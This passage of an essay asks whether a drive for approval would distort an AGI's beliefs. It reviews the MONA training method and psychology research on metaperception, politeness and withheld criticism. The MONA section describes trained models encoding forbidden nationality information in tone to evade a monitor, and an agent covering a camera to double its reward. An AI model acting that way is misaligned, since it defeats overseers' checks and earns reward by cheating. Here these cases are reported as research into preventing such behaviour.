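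The second environment involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in its tone. Given an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it credited a Welsh applicant with a "very low debt-to-income ratio" but described an English applicant as having "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its decisions.

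The monitor apparently contributed little to this result. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, but the ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

In the third environment, a small grid called Camera Dropbox, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the episode. With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in two boxes for twice the reward. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent sometimes needed a longer horizon to succeed, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that let it succeed without cheating.

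MONA stopped working when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the copy's score as the approval for the first step. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. This idea is related to decoupled approval, which tries to keep the agent from influencing the overseer's feedback. Alex's imagined Hugh meets Farquhar's condition because he reacts to the trick before it succeeds.

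MONA removes the agent's reward for befriending Hugh on Monday so that he rates Friday's work generously, but the agent can still be rewarded for misleading him on Monday with a flattering report. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards but still has an incentive to control the approval of its current action. They say the method can't fix sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Anyone who adopted MONA would need another way to keep each judgement honest.

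Training with MONA also sacrifices some performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, since no human overseer would have approved it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues considered this sacrifice unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed MONA for much more capable ones. They give no guarantee that it prevents cheating, because an agent might take the first step of a trick by chance and then learn to exploit it. They also tested whether two agents would learn to collude in a fourth environment, a series of auctions. The agents did not reliably learn to collude even with ordinary training, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would help.

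In MONA's main experiments on the grid, the approval came from a known good policy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with a learned predictor. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of cheating, and the approval was the difference:

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
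|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA researchers had released. Only the last is a new result, from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most of Heath's configurations were run only once. Longer training might have produced either good behaviour or cheating. Heath suggests that the predictor may have been too weak for the agent to learn much from it, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

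## How accurately people judge what others think of them

If Byrnes is right that people have an innate drive for approval, we can study how such a drive affects an agent's beliefs by checking how accurately people judge what others think of them. If wanting approval corrupts these judgments, people should usually overestimate how much others like them. If predictive learning keeps the judgments accurate, people should be roughly right and should improve as they get to know someone.

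In psychology, a metaperception is a person's belief about how others see them. In a typical experiment, Nadia guesses how Owen would rate her, and Owen rates her in private. Her guess stands for Â, and his rating stands for A, his true opinion.

### Thinking well of oneself

People tend to have flattering views of themselves. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the average peer. If the differences follow a normal curve, nearly four people in five put themselves above average. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities. In an older survey of a million students taking the SAT, an American college entrance test, 85% thought they were better than average at getting along with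 others.

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that such "positive illusions" are normal and good for mental health. The meta-analysis *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, which covers 299 samples and about 127,000 people, largely supports the claim about mental health. Self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants, was associated with greater life satisfaction and less depression, and predicted better adjustment later. It was less clearly related to how other people saw the self-enhancers.

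But a person can have a flattering view of herself without an inflated Â. Suppose Nadia rates the average colleague's kindness at 4.5 out of 7 and her own at 5, while Owen privately rates hers at 5.6. If she guesses that he would give her a 5, she underestimates his opinion of her even though she thinks she is kinder than average.

*More Than You Suppose, People Like You*, from Macmillan Learning, reports that the psychologists Norhan Elsaadawy and Erika Carlson ran six studies with more than 2,000 university students and found that most people underestimate how positively others see them. An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology adds that this was true of most personality traits, and with close acquaintances as well as people the students had just met. It explains that people assume others see them as they see themselves, and that they tend to see themselves less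 favourably than others do.

### Guessing from the self

Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, found that people rely heavily on their view of themselves when judging how others see them. They reviewed eight studies with 569 participants, including housemates, members of fraternities and sororities, strangers in short conversations and students on mock dates. Each participant rated several people and guessed how several people had rated them.

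Studying a single pair can't show why a guess was right. If Nadia correctly guesses that Owen likes her, she may have noticed how he behaves, or she may think that everyone likes her. Kenny and DePaulo therefore divide each rating into three parts:

Owen's liking for Nadia = how much Owen likes people in general + how much people in general like Nadia + what is particular to Owen and Nadia

They divide Nadia's guess the same way, into how much she thinks people in general like her, how much people in general think Owen likes them, and how much more or less she thinks Owen likes her than those two parts would predict.

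On average, 55% of the variation in people's guesses about how much others liked them came from differences between the guessers. Some thought nearly everyone liked them, and others thought few people did. Only 4% came from differences between the people whose opinions they were guessing. For actual liking, the liker's general warmth accounted for only 26% of the variation, and the liked person's general popularity accounted for 14%. The remaining 60% came from the particular pair and measurement error.

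People knew roughly how popular they were, but much less about who liked them. The correlation between guessed and real popularity averaged 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for guesses about which people liked them more than others did averaged only 0.18. Guesses about how others saw their traits, such as intelligence or kindness, showed a similar gap, with 0.51 for how people saw them in general and 0.13 for how individual views differed. Nadia may know that her office is fairly fond of her but have almost no idea whether Owen likes her more or less than the others do.

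Kenny and DePaulo conclude that people infer what others think of them mainly from how they see themselves, and much less from how others react. After correction for measurement error, people's self-ratings correlated at 0.87, on average, with their guesses about how others saw them in general.

However, people don't rely only on their view of themselves to guess what others think of them. Kenny and DePaulo cite an experiment in which women received feedback on their performance in front of an observer. The women thought the feedback would change the observer's opinion of them, although it didn't change their own. *ARRMA* describes an experiment in which students who followed a script when dealing with another person could still predict how that person judged them. Likewise, if Nadia spills coffee over the accounts, she knows how it looks to Owen without checking his face.

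Nadia may also assume that liking is mutual. How much people liked a particular person correlated at 0.56 with how much they thought that person liked them, while the two people's actual liking for each other correlated at only 0.21. If Nadia comes to like Owen, her Â is likely to rise even if he has given no sign that he likes her. This resembles the cross-talk that Byrnes describes, in which Nadia's own delight in trains is mistaken for Owen's, though the correlation doesn't show that the same mechanism is responsible.

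Living together didn't make people much more accurate. In one of the eight studies, students shared housing in groups of eight. Their accuracy about which housemates particularly liked them was 0.35 after one week and 0.43 after eight weeks, while their accuracy about their general popularity fell from 0.40 to 0.21. In *Meta-Accuracy Among Acquainted Individuals*, Levesque studied 15 groups of acquaintances and also found that people's guesses about how others saw their traits depended mainly on who was guessing. These results are a problem for the view that predictive learning keeps Â accurate, because eight weeks of living together should have produced many prediction errors. They are less surprising if housemates are too polite to show whom they dislike.

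Two of the studies come close to testing whether wanting approval inflates the estimate, because they included a questionnaire on the need for social approval. People with a greater need thought that others liked them more (correlations of 0.39 and 0.52). But in the study with the 0.52 correlation, others did like them more (a correlation of 0.34). People who want approval may put more effort into earning it, in which case their higher Â is at least partly correct. Kenny and DePaulo note that people who score highly on this need describe themselves in glowing terms, so some of them may simply have answered favorably throughout.

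These correlations don't show whether people guess too high or too low. If Nadia guessed that everyone rated her two points higher than they did, her guesses would still correlate perfectly with their actual ratings.

### The liking gap

Researchers have to compare the average guess with the average rating to find out whether people guess too high or too low. Boothby et al. (2018), in *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, recruited 36 people from in and around Yale University and had them talk in pairs for five minutes, using a list of ice-breaker questions. The partners then went to separate rooms and each answered eight questions on a 7-point scale, four about how much they liked the other person and four about how much they thought the other person liked them.

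The researchers left out one pair who turned out to be close friends. Among the rest, liking averaged 5.82 and the guesses averaged 5.17. Every rating that one person gives is a rating that the partner receives, so the average received was also 5.82. As a group, the participants had underestimated how much their partners liked them by 0.65 points. Boothby et al. call this the liking gap, and they found it in several settings:

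| Participants | Conversation | What they rated | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 people near Yale | 5 minutes, with set questions | Liking, out of 7 | 0.65 |
| 84 Yale students and graduates | 5 minutes, on anything | Liking, out of 7 | 0.57 |
| 102 students and members of the public at Harvard | 2 to 45 minutes, as they chose | Liking, out of 7 | 0.38 |
| 100 people at British workshops on talking to strangers | About 5 minutes | How interesting the other person was, out of 5 | 0.68 |

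People who talked for longer liked each other more, but they still underestimated how much they were liked by about the same amount. Boothby et al. also followed 102 first-year students who shared college suites and found that the gap lasted for several months. *Who Will Be My Friend?* reports that among children aged 4 to 11, the gap began to appear at about 5, when children become more aware of how others see them.

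Boothby et al. call the gap an illusion that persists after people meet, and say that in the workshops a conversation made it worse. Before talking, people expected their partner to find them 0.37 points less interesting than they would find their partner. Afterwards the difference was 0.68. But the opinions being compared with the guesses had also changed. Participants expected a rating of 3.22 before the conversation and guessed 3.61 after it, while the ratings they received averaged about 4.30. Their error relative to their partners' final opinions fell from about 1.1 points to 0.7, so they had learned from the conversation but still guessed too low.

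The participants may also have known how much they were liked but given modest answers. Those in the laboratory received a flat fee, so accurate guesses earned them nothing extra. Boothby et al. reply that the gap depended on shyness, at 1.14 points in the shyest third of the first group and only 0.25 in the least shy third. They think modesty alone wouldn't produce this pattern. The reply isn't very strong, because shy people may also be more reluctant to claim that someone likes them.

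Another problem with the shyness figures is that they compare a person's guess with that person's own liking for the partner, not with the partner's liking for them. The two comparisons give the same average over the whole group, but may give different averages for the shyest or least shy third. The shyest people liked their partners more than the least shy did (6.16 against 5.57), which widened their gap, while their guesses were only slightly lower (5.02 against 5.32). If partners liked both kinds of people equally, at the average of 5.82, the shyest underestimated by 0.8 points and the least shy by 0.5, so outgoing people may have a liking gap too. A more recent paper by Tissera and colleagues (2025), as described by the British Psychological Society, treats actual and perceived liking gaps separately.

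### Looking inward

Boothby et al. tested whether the gap arises because people hide their liking. Two trained observers watched 15 of the recorded conversations and rated how much each person liked the other. When the observers' rating was one point higher, the person's real liking was 0.71 points higher on average. The partner's guess was only 0.38 points higher, an increase that could easily have been chance. Boothby et al. conclude that people show their liking and that their partners overlook it. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only 15 conversations. The plausible range for the 0.38 figure runs from −0.17 to 0.91, which includes 0.71, so the partners may have used the signals nearly as well as the observers did.

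The partners may have been too focused on their own performance. In the experiment with 84 students and graduates, participants described three moments that had shaped their impression of the other person and three that they thought had shaped the other person's impression of them. They rated the second set as more negative. This difference statistically accounted for about a quarter of the gap, or 0.14 of 0.57 points. But participants described the moments after guessing how much their partner liked them, so a low guess could also have brought the bad moments to mind.

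A related error is the spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how much others notice about them. In one experiment, students who entered a room wearing an embarrassing T-shirt guessed that about twice as many people had noticed the picture on it as actually had. A person starts from her own vivid experience and doesn't adjust enough for the fact that others don't share it. If Nadia fluffs the end of a joke, she may still be replaying it after Owen has forgotten it. The spotlight effect doesn't always lower Â, because she is also likely to overestimate how many people noticed a triumph.

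These findings count against a simple version of the claim that reward corrupts the estimate. Nadia could find reasons in an ambiguous five minutes to think that Owen likes her, but people in her situation tend to reach the less pleasant conclusion, partly because they dwell on their mistakes. Anxiety about disapproval may outweigh the pull of reward here.

The experiments, though, record what people believe after a conversation, when they have had time to reflect, so they don't settle what happens during it. Byrnes's circuit reacts to the smile itself, so Nadia could enjoy Owen's smile as they talk and decide an hour later that he had been bored.

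### Knowing one's place

People also judge their status, meaning how much prominence, respect and influence others see them as having. *Knowing your place* (2006) reports two studies of face-to-face groups that compared members' views of their own status with the group's view. Members were highly accurate and tended to underrate themselves when they erred. Those who overrated their status were less socially accepted.

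That correlation could also arise because people whom a group rejects console themselves by exaggerating their importance. Anderson, Ames and Gosling (2008), in *Punishing hubris*, therefore included an experiment that manipulated whether people overrated their status, alongside studies of laboratory groups and real ones. The results supported their view that groups penalize people who overrate their status, and that most people avoid this penalty by judging their status correctly.

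Status may also be easier to judge than one person's liking because it depends on the whole group. Kenny and DePaulo found that people are much better at judging how others see them in general than how a particular person sees them. Status also has visible effects. If Nadia tries to take over a meeting and nobody follows her, she learns something about her status that she couldn't have learned from Owen's polite smile.

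Overrating one's ability seems to have different consequences. In studies of pairs and groups working on tasks, people with inflated views of their own ability tended to gain status because their peers took them for competent. This fits the idea that self-deception helps people persuade others. Nadia might therefore benefit from believing that she is a brilliant accountant, but be harmed by believing that everyone in the office defers to her.

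### Good news and bad news

People could underestimate how well others think of them and still give more weight to praise than to criticism. Korn and colleagues (2012), in *Positively biased processing of self-relevant social feedback*, tested for this bias towards praise in people who had met in person and rated one another's character. Participants rated their own traits, saw how their peers had rated them, and later rated themselves again. They moved their self-ratings further towards peer ratings that were better than their own than towards ones that were worse.

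*Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* also used feedback from people the participants had met. It measured the bias as a larger change after desirable than undesirable feedback, and found no difference in this bias between East Asian and Western participants. According to *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses*, people update more strongly towards positive feedback about themselves than about someone else. A general habit of believing nice things would not explain this difference, because it would affect both equally.

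Suppose Nadia rates her own patience at 5 out of 7. One colleague gives her 7 and another gives her 3. If she moves 40% of the way towards praise and 20% of the way towards criticism, the praise raises her rating to 5.8 and the criticism then lowers it to 5.24. Her rating of herself rises slightly, even though the two opinions average 5. After a hundred such pairs of opinions, it would be about 5.5, where praise raises it as much as criticism lowers it.

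But the final rating in these experiments is Nadia's view of herself. Both colleagues have told her what they think, so her Â for each can be perfectly accurate even if she decides that the critic is wrong. The bias affects Â only indirectly. People guess what strangers think of them largely from their view of themselves, so an inflated self-view would raise Nadia's Â for the next person she meets.

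People may also resist feedback because it doesn't fit how they see themselves. *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* distinguishes this wish for a stable self-image from the wish for a flattering one. If Nadia is sure she is unsociable and Owen calls her sociable, accepting the compliment would flatter her but contradict her self-image. If she already thinks she is sociable, the compliment satisfies both wishes. Among people who already think well of themselves, some of the apparent preference for praise could therefore be a preference for consistency.

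People can also deal with criticism by thinking less of the critic. In *How positive and negative feedback following real interactions changes subsequent sender ratings*, participants interacted with peers and then received positive or negative evaluations that supposedly came from those peers. They took in the criticism, since they adjusted what feedback they expected from each peer, and they also quickly changed their ratings of the peers' traits. *Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory* found something similar in a task where participants identified emotions portrayed by actors. They rated an actor as more credible after learning that they had answered correctly, and as less credible after learning that they had been wrong. Nadia similarly escapes disapproval when she comes to see Owen as an enemy.

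### Experiments with a correct answer

Character traits have no objective score, so it is hard to say how much a reasonable person should revise their beliefs after a compliment. Economists have avoided this problem by giving people feedback of known reliability and comparing how they revise their beliefs with what Bayes' rule prescribes.

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) ranked participants on intelligence and on beauty as judged by other participants, then told each participant whether they ranked above or below particular other people. Participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, they updated erratically, gave little weight to the strength of the evidence and were less willing to learn more. In a task that didn't affect their self-image, the direction of the news made no difference.

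In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues gave people messages about whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence quiz. The messages were right 75% of the time, so someone who put their chance of being in the top half at 50% should have raised it to 75% after a favourable message or lowered it to 25% after an unfavourable one. On average, people changed their estimates less than they should have after either message, but they changed them more after good news than after bad.

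*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2019) found no such effect of desire. The study compared how people responded to news about their own performance, money and neutral facts. Their updating departed from Bayes' rule in similar ways in all three cases, so Coutts warns against taking an uneven response to good and bad news as evidence of wishful thinking.

How people's beliefs change in the weeks after feedback may matter more than their first reaction to it. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on an intelligence test and measured their beliefs either soon afterwards or a month later. Good and bad news both changed beliefs at first. After a month, the effect of the good news remained, but the effect of the bad news had faded and people were worse at recalling it. The bias shrank when accurate beliefs earned them money. An agent could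 respond correctly to each criticism and still come to overestimate how much others approve of it, because it forgets criticism faster than praise.

Some of the psychological work is also open to a statistical objection. *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Punit Shah and colleagues, 2016) examined experiments in which people estimate their own risk of some misfortune, learn the average risk and then estimate their own again. It showed that the usual analysis can make an unbiased person look optimistic.

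For example, suppose Nadia thinks that 30% of cyclists in her town will have a bike stolen. She keeps hers indoors, which halves the odds, so she puts her own risk at about 18%. She then learns that the true average is 20%. The experimenter classes this as bad news because it is higher than her estimate of her own risk. But Nadia had expected the average to be 30%, so for her it is good news, and she correctly lowers her estimate of her own risk to about 11%. The experimenter then records that she became more optimistic in response to bad news.

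This mistake can't arise when the feedback is a rating of Nadia herself, as in the study by Korn and colleagues. A weaker form of the objection still applies, because the right response depends on how reliable she thinks her peers are. If she has good reason to think that harsh ratings from near-strangers are less informative than kind ones, an uneven response could be reasonable. The evidence that desire affects how people update their view of themselves is suggestive but disputed, and there is even less evidence that it affects their estimate of a particular person's opinion.

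### Cost, ambiguity and feedback

People overestimate how they compare with others on loosely defined traits, judge their status in a group well, and underestimate how much a new acquaintance likes them. These judgments differ in accuracy partly because the consequences of being wrong differ. Nobody is likely to challenge a person who privately thinks she is kinder than average, but her colleagues will resent it if she acts as though she were in charge.

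People may also underestimate how much their conversation partners like them because overestimating is worse. Suppose each point by which Nadia overestimates Owen's liking is three times as bad for her as each point by which she underestimates it, because an unwelcome invitation is worse than a missed one. To minimise the expected harm, she should pick a guess with only a 1 / (1 + 3) = 25% chance that the truth is lower. If her beliefs about his liking follow a normal curve with a mean of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 1, that guess is about 5.1. These numbers are invented, but they show that a moderate difference in harm could produce a gap as large as the one Boothby et al. found. Nadia wouldn't need a false belief to guess this low, because she could know that Owen probably likes her and still act cautiously.

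Ambiguity allows larger errors but doesn't determine their direction. Zell and colleagues found more self-enhancement for traits than for abilities, which are less ambiguous. A stranger's opinion after five minutes is also highly ambiguous, but people underestimate how favorable it is.

Feedback seems to correct people's estimates mainly when it is hard to avoid. If Nadia overestimates how much Owen likes her, she may invite him somewhere, and his refusal can correct her. If she underestimates it, she doesn't ask, so she doesn't find out she was wrong. Underestimates can therefore last longer than overestimates. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Students who shared a suite met constantly whether or not they sought each other out, and they still had a liking gap months later, so frequent contact apparently isn't enough to show people what others think of them.

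If the consequences of a wrong guess and feedback from others keep people's estimates modest, this depends on others being able to snub them. Most of these experiments involved students and strangers on a fairly equal footing. A manager whose staff accept every invitation doesn't get the refusal that would have corrected Nadia, and neither would an AGI that nobody could risk offending. Its estimate of what others think of it might then resemble people's private ratings of their own kindness more than their cautious guesses about what a stranger thinks of them.

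## Politeness and withheld criticism

An agent that weighs and remembers praise and criticism equally can still misjudge what people think of it, because people often keep criticism to themselves.

When Nadia guesses Owen's opinion incorrectly, researchers need to know what he told her to determine whether she misread the evidence or the evidence was misleading. DePaulo and Bell (1996), in *Truth and Investment*, point out that most studies leave out what was said and compare only the perceiver's guess with the other person's private opinion.

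### Keeping quiet about bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named people's reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they wanted to show that bad news alone was enough to cause the reluctance, so they designed an experiment to exclude other causes, such as the messenger's relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

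*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment in which researchers pretended to lose postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, people returned more of the cards that carried good news, but only when the message was important. The finders didn't know the recipients, so friendship can't explain the difference.

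People may withhold bad news to protect themselves or to spare the recipient. In an experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation* found that participants were most reluctant to share news when it was bad, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text message or by email. The result fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern about how they would look.

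People also withhold criticism that would be easy to act on. Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *“Just Letting You Know …” Underestimating Others’ Desire for Constructive Feedback*, sent researchers onto a university campus with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on their faces. Each researcher chatted with passers-by before handing them a survey. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed the mark, four (2.6%) had told the researcher about it. Another 57 said they hadn't noticed, though Abi-Esber and colleagues suspect some were avoiding the subject.

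When asked why they had kept quiet, people gave reasons to do with themselves, such as not wanting to seem rude, in 37% of comments. They mentioned the researcher's feelings in 40% of comments, and that speaking up might help her in only 3%.

At that rate, silence provides almost no evidence. If Nadia thinks there is a 50% chance that her face is clean, one person's silence should raise this to only 50.7%. If twenty people independently say nothing, it should rise to about 63%.

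In five further experiments with 1,984 participants, Abi-Esber and colleagues found that people underestimate how much others want constructive feedback. In one, a public-speaking contest with prize money, speakers who received less of this feedback improved less. Encouraging people to take the other person's perspective made their estimates more accurate, but a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology says it didn't entirely close the gap. Nadia may therefore lack good evidence of Owen's opinion because he underestimates how much she wants feedback.

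Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has faced allegations of falsified data in other work. Her three co-authors audited this paper and reported in Many Co-Authors' *Living #5* that she took no part in collecting or analysing the data. They found nothing that would affect the interpretation of the results.

### Everyday lies

Sometimes people go further and pretend to approve. DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), in *Lying in Everyday Life*, asked 77 students and 70 members of the public to record their conversations and their lies for a week. They counted any deliberate attempt to mislead as a lie, except saying "fine" to a routine "how are you?". The students reported about two lies a day and the others about one.

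People lied for their own benefit about twice as often as for someone else's, though women talking to women told both kinds of lies about equally often. People pretended to feel more positive than they did in about a quarter of all their lies, but more negative in only 3% of the students' lies and 1% of the other participants'. Random errors in what people say would partly cancel out over many conversations, but these errors don't because nearly all of them flatter the listener.

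The liars also had little reason to stop. About a week later, the students knew that 23% of their lies had been discovered, and the other participants knew that 15% of theirs had been. Participants said they would tell most of the lies again. These figures come from the liars' own reports, so they may leave out lies that listeners noticed without showing it.

### Discussing a painting with the artist

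DePaulo and Bell compared people's private opinions with what they said aloud. They had 94 psychology students choose the two paintings they liked most and the two they liked least from a set of 19, rate them out of 9, and write down what they liked and disliked about each. Each participant then discussed the four paintings with an art student, who claimed that one liked and one disliked painting were special to her, because she had painted them or because they were among her favourites.

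Before the discussion, the experimenters asked some participants to be honest, asked others to be polite, and gave the rest no instructions. For the paintings that participants disliked, the results were:

| Instructions | Openly disliked an ordinary painting | Openly disliked a special painting | Claimed to like a special painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 56% | 62% | 3% |
| None | 64% | 40% | 16% |
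| Be polite | 47% | 22% | 16% |

In private, participants had rated the paintings the art student cared about almost the same as the others. But when given no instructions, they were much less willing to criticise a painting once they knew the student cared about it. An agent that visibly wants approval may therefore get less reliable evidence of it than one that seems indifferent.

Outright lies were fairly rare, partly because participants could mislead the artist in ways they could defend if challenged. They listed more things they liked about the special paintings and fewer they disliked, including merits they hadn't noted before. They also criticised other artists' work openly while saying less against hers, which implied that hers was better.

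Another 21 students watched recordings and judged how much each participant really liked each painting. They knew which paintings were special, but not what instructions the participants had received or what they had written. For the special paintings that participants disliked, the true ratings averaged 2.3 and the judges' guesses averaged 3.8. For the special paintings they liked, the true ratings averaged 7.4 and the guesses averaged 6.0.

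The judges could therefore tell the paintings apart, but their guesses were too close to the middle. Across all four kinds of painting, both the true ratings and the guesses averaged about 4.8. Sensible observers who lacked clear evidence would be expected to guess in roughly this way, so much of the error seems to come from what people were willing to say.

Cautious guesses of this kind might also contribute to the liking gap. Most people who have just had a pleasant chat do like each other, so a listener who heavily discounts friendly remarks will usually underestimate how much the other person likes them.

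People can discount praise when they know why someone might be giving it. DePaulo and Bell gave 65 other people transcripts of some of the conversations. Readers who knew that the artist was discussing her own work estimated the participants' liking for it at 4.7 out of 9 on average, while readers who didn't know this estimated it at 5.4. But the study doesn't show what an artist hoping for approval would have believed, because the judges and readers had nothing to gain from believing the praise, and the art students were working for the experimenters.

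In *Liking and Lying*, Bell and DePaulo (1996) led 48 women to like or dislike an art student, and found that the women told more kind lies when they liked the student. This makes it harder to say what counts as an error about approval. If Owen praises Nadia's buns because he is fond of her, she may be wrong about the buns but right that he approves of her.

### Being informative, kind and well regarded

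Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, treat politeness as a compromise between conveying information, being kind and making a good impression. Their model gives each possible remark a utility, which can be written as:

U = w₁ × U(inform) + w₂ × U(kind) + w₃ × U(present)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ represent how much the speaker cares about each goal. U(inform) is higher when the remark leads the listener closer to the truth, and U(kind) is higher when she will like what it leads her to believe. U(present) depends on what she will conclude about the speaker's motives, since he wants to seem both honest and kind. The speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher utility, but he doesn't always choose the one with the highest.

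Suppose Owen dislikes the buns and is considering three remarks. The scores here are invented, and he weights his goals equally:

| Remark | Inform | Kind | Present | Average of first two | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They're awful." | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "They're delicious." | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| "They're not my favourite." | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

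The vague remark would be his last choice if he cared only about informing her and being kind, but it becomes his first choice when he also cares how he comes across, because it shows that he is trying to be both truthful and considerate.

The full model predicted with high accuracy which remarks people would choose in socially sensitive situations, and it did better than versions with only some of the goals. This supports including all three goals in a description of what people say, though it doesn't show that speakers calculate utilities. *Talking with tact*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, models how a listener infers what the speaker thinks from a remark.

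The third goal is a desire for approval. If Owen has the drive that Byrnes describes, he wants Nadia's approval, which gives him a reason to hide his disapproval of her buns. So a drive that makes people care about each other's opinions can also make those opinions harder to discover.

### What praise is worth

The right discount depends on how often people praise things they dislike. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Owen liked her buns. He would praise them with probability 0.95 if he did, and with probability 0.70 if he didn't. After he praises them, Bayes' rule gives:

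Â = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.475 / 0.825 = 0.58

If she believes that people praise only 10% of the things they dislike, she gets a very different answer:

Â = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 = 0.90

She reasoned correctly from a mistaken assumption about politeness. The expectation argument doesn't apply here, because it requires her probabilities for what Owen will say to be right. Over many conversations with people who are equally likely to like or dislike her buns, her estimate would average about 0.76 instead of 0.5.

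The painting experiment suggests that some kinds of praise are better evidence than this example implies. Among participants told to be polite or given no instructions, about 80% explicitly said they liked a special painting when they did, compared with 16% when they didn't. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the estimated probability that someone who says "I like it" does like the painting is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.16) = 0.83.

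Hearing no verdict is also informative. Without instructions, 21% of participants who liked a special painting didn't say so. Of those who disliked one, about 44% said neither that they liked it nor that they disliked it, assuming nobody said both. If the art student heard no verdict, the chance that the participant liked the painting would be 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.44) = 0.32. An agent that counted only praise and open criticism would miss this evidence.

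### Learning how much to discount

Nadia can't learn the right discount just by counting how often people praise her. In the first example, half of her colleagues like the buns, and 82.5% of all her colleagues praise them. If she thinks that only 10% of people who dislike the buns would praise them, she can explain the same figure by assuming that 85% like them:

0.853 × 0.95 + 0.147 × 0.10 = 0.825

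Both explanations predict the amount of praise she hears, so predictive learning has no error to correct if praise is her only evidence.

Nadia occasionally discovers that a compliment was insincere, but she could easily underestimate how many others were too. Suppose half of her 200 colleagues like the buns, and she hears 95 sincere compliments and 70 insincere ones. If she discovers 15% of the insincere ones, she will know of about 10. If she takes the other 155 compliments at face value, she will think that 94% of the praise was sincere, when only 58% was. To correct for this, she would need to know what share of the lies she discovers, which she can't work out without knowing how many she has missed.

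She would do better to find out which compliments in a random sample were sincere. Out of 20, she should expect about eight to be insincere. Anonymous ratings are one way to get more candid opinions, although the people who respond may not be a random sample.

Nadia can also find evidence of insincere praise without anyone confessing. Owen may leave half his bun, or praise Zoe's cake to her face and complain about it after she leaves. Nadia also knows how often she praises food she dislikes. People can probably use their own habits as a guide to how often others do the same, but an AGI that never told white lies would have no such habit to draw on.

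An AGI might learn something about politeness from text, since novels and diaries often reveal what people think as well as what they say. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao found that language models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced important features of human politeness. This suggests that models can learn the conventions, but a model that speaks politely may still take other people's politeness too literally. An AGI would also have to learn how the people around it behave, since how much it should discount polite remarks varies from one group to another.

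### Criticising someone powerful

Power could give people more reasons to withhold criticism. If Nadia becomes Owen's boss, he may worry about his job as well as her feelings. In Yoon and colleagues' terms, he will probably put more weight on the impression he makes. None of the experiments above compared what people say to a boss with what they say to an equal.

Suppose that after Nadia's promotion, people who dislike her buns praise them 90% of the time instead of 70%. The probability that someone who praises the buns likes them is then only 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45) = 0.51, barely above her starting estimate. The overall share of colleagues who praise her rises from 82.5% to 92.5%, although nobody's opinion of the buns has changed.

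Nadia could badly misread this change even if she had learned the right discount before her promotion. If she still assumes that 70% of people who dislike her buns praise them, she will conclude that the share who like them has risen from 50% to 90%:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.925

Her power may also give her fewer chances to discover the mistake, because people who hear Owen complain may be afraid to tell her, even if she never surrounded herself with yes-men.

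An AGI might at first hear more frank criticism than Nadia does, because people may not think a machine has feelings to hurt. But people who depended on the AGI for their work or feared what it might do would still have reason to hide their disapproval, especially if it visibly wanted to be liked.

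## Faces, gaze, smiles and laughter as evidence of approval

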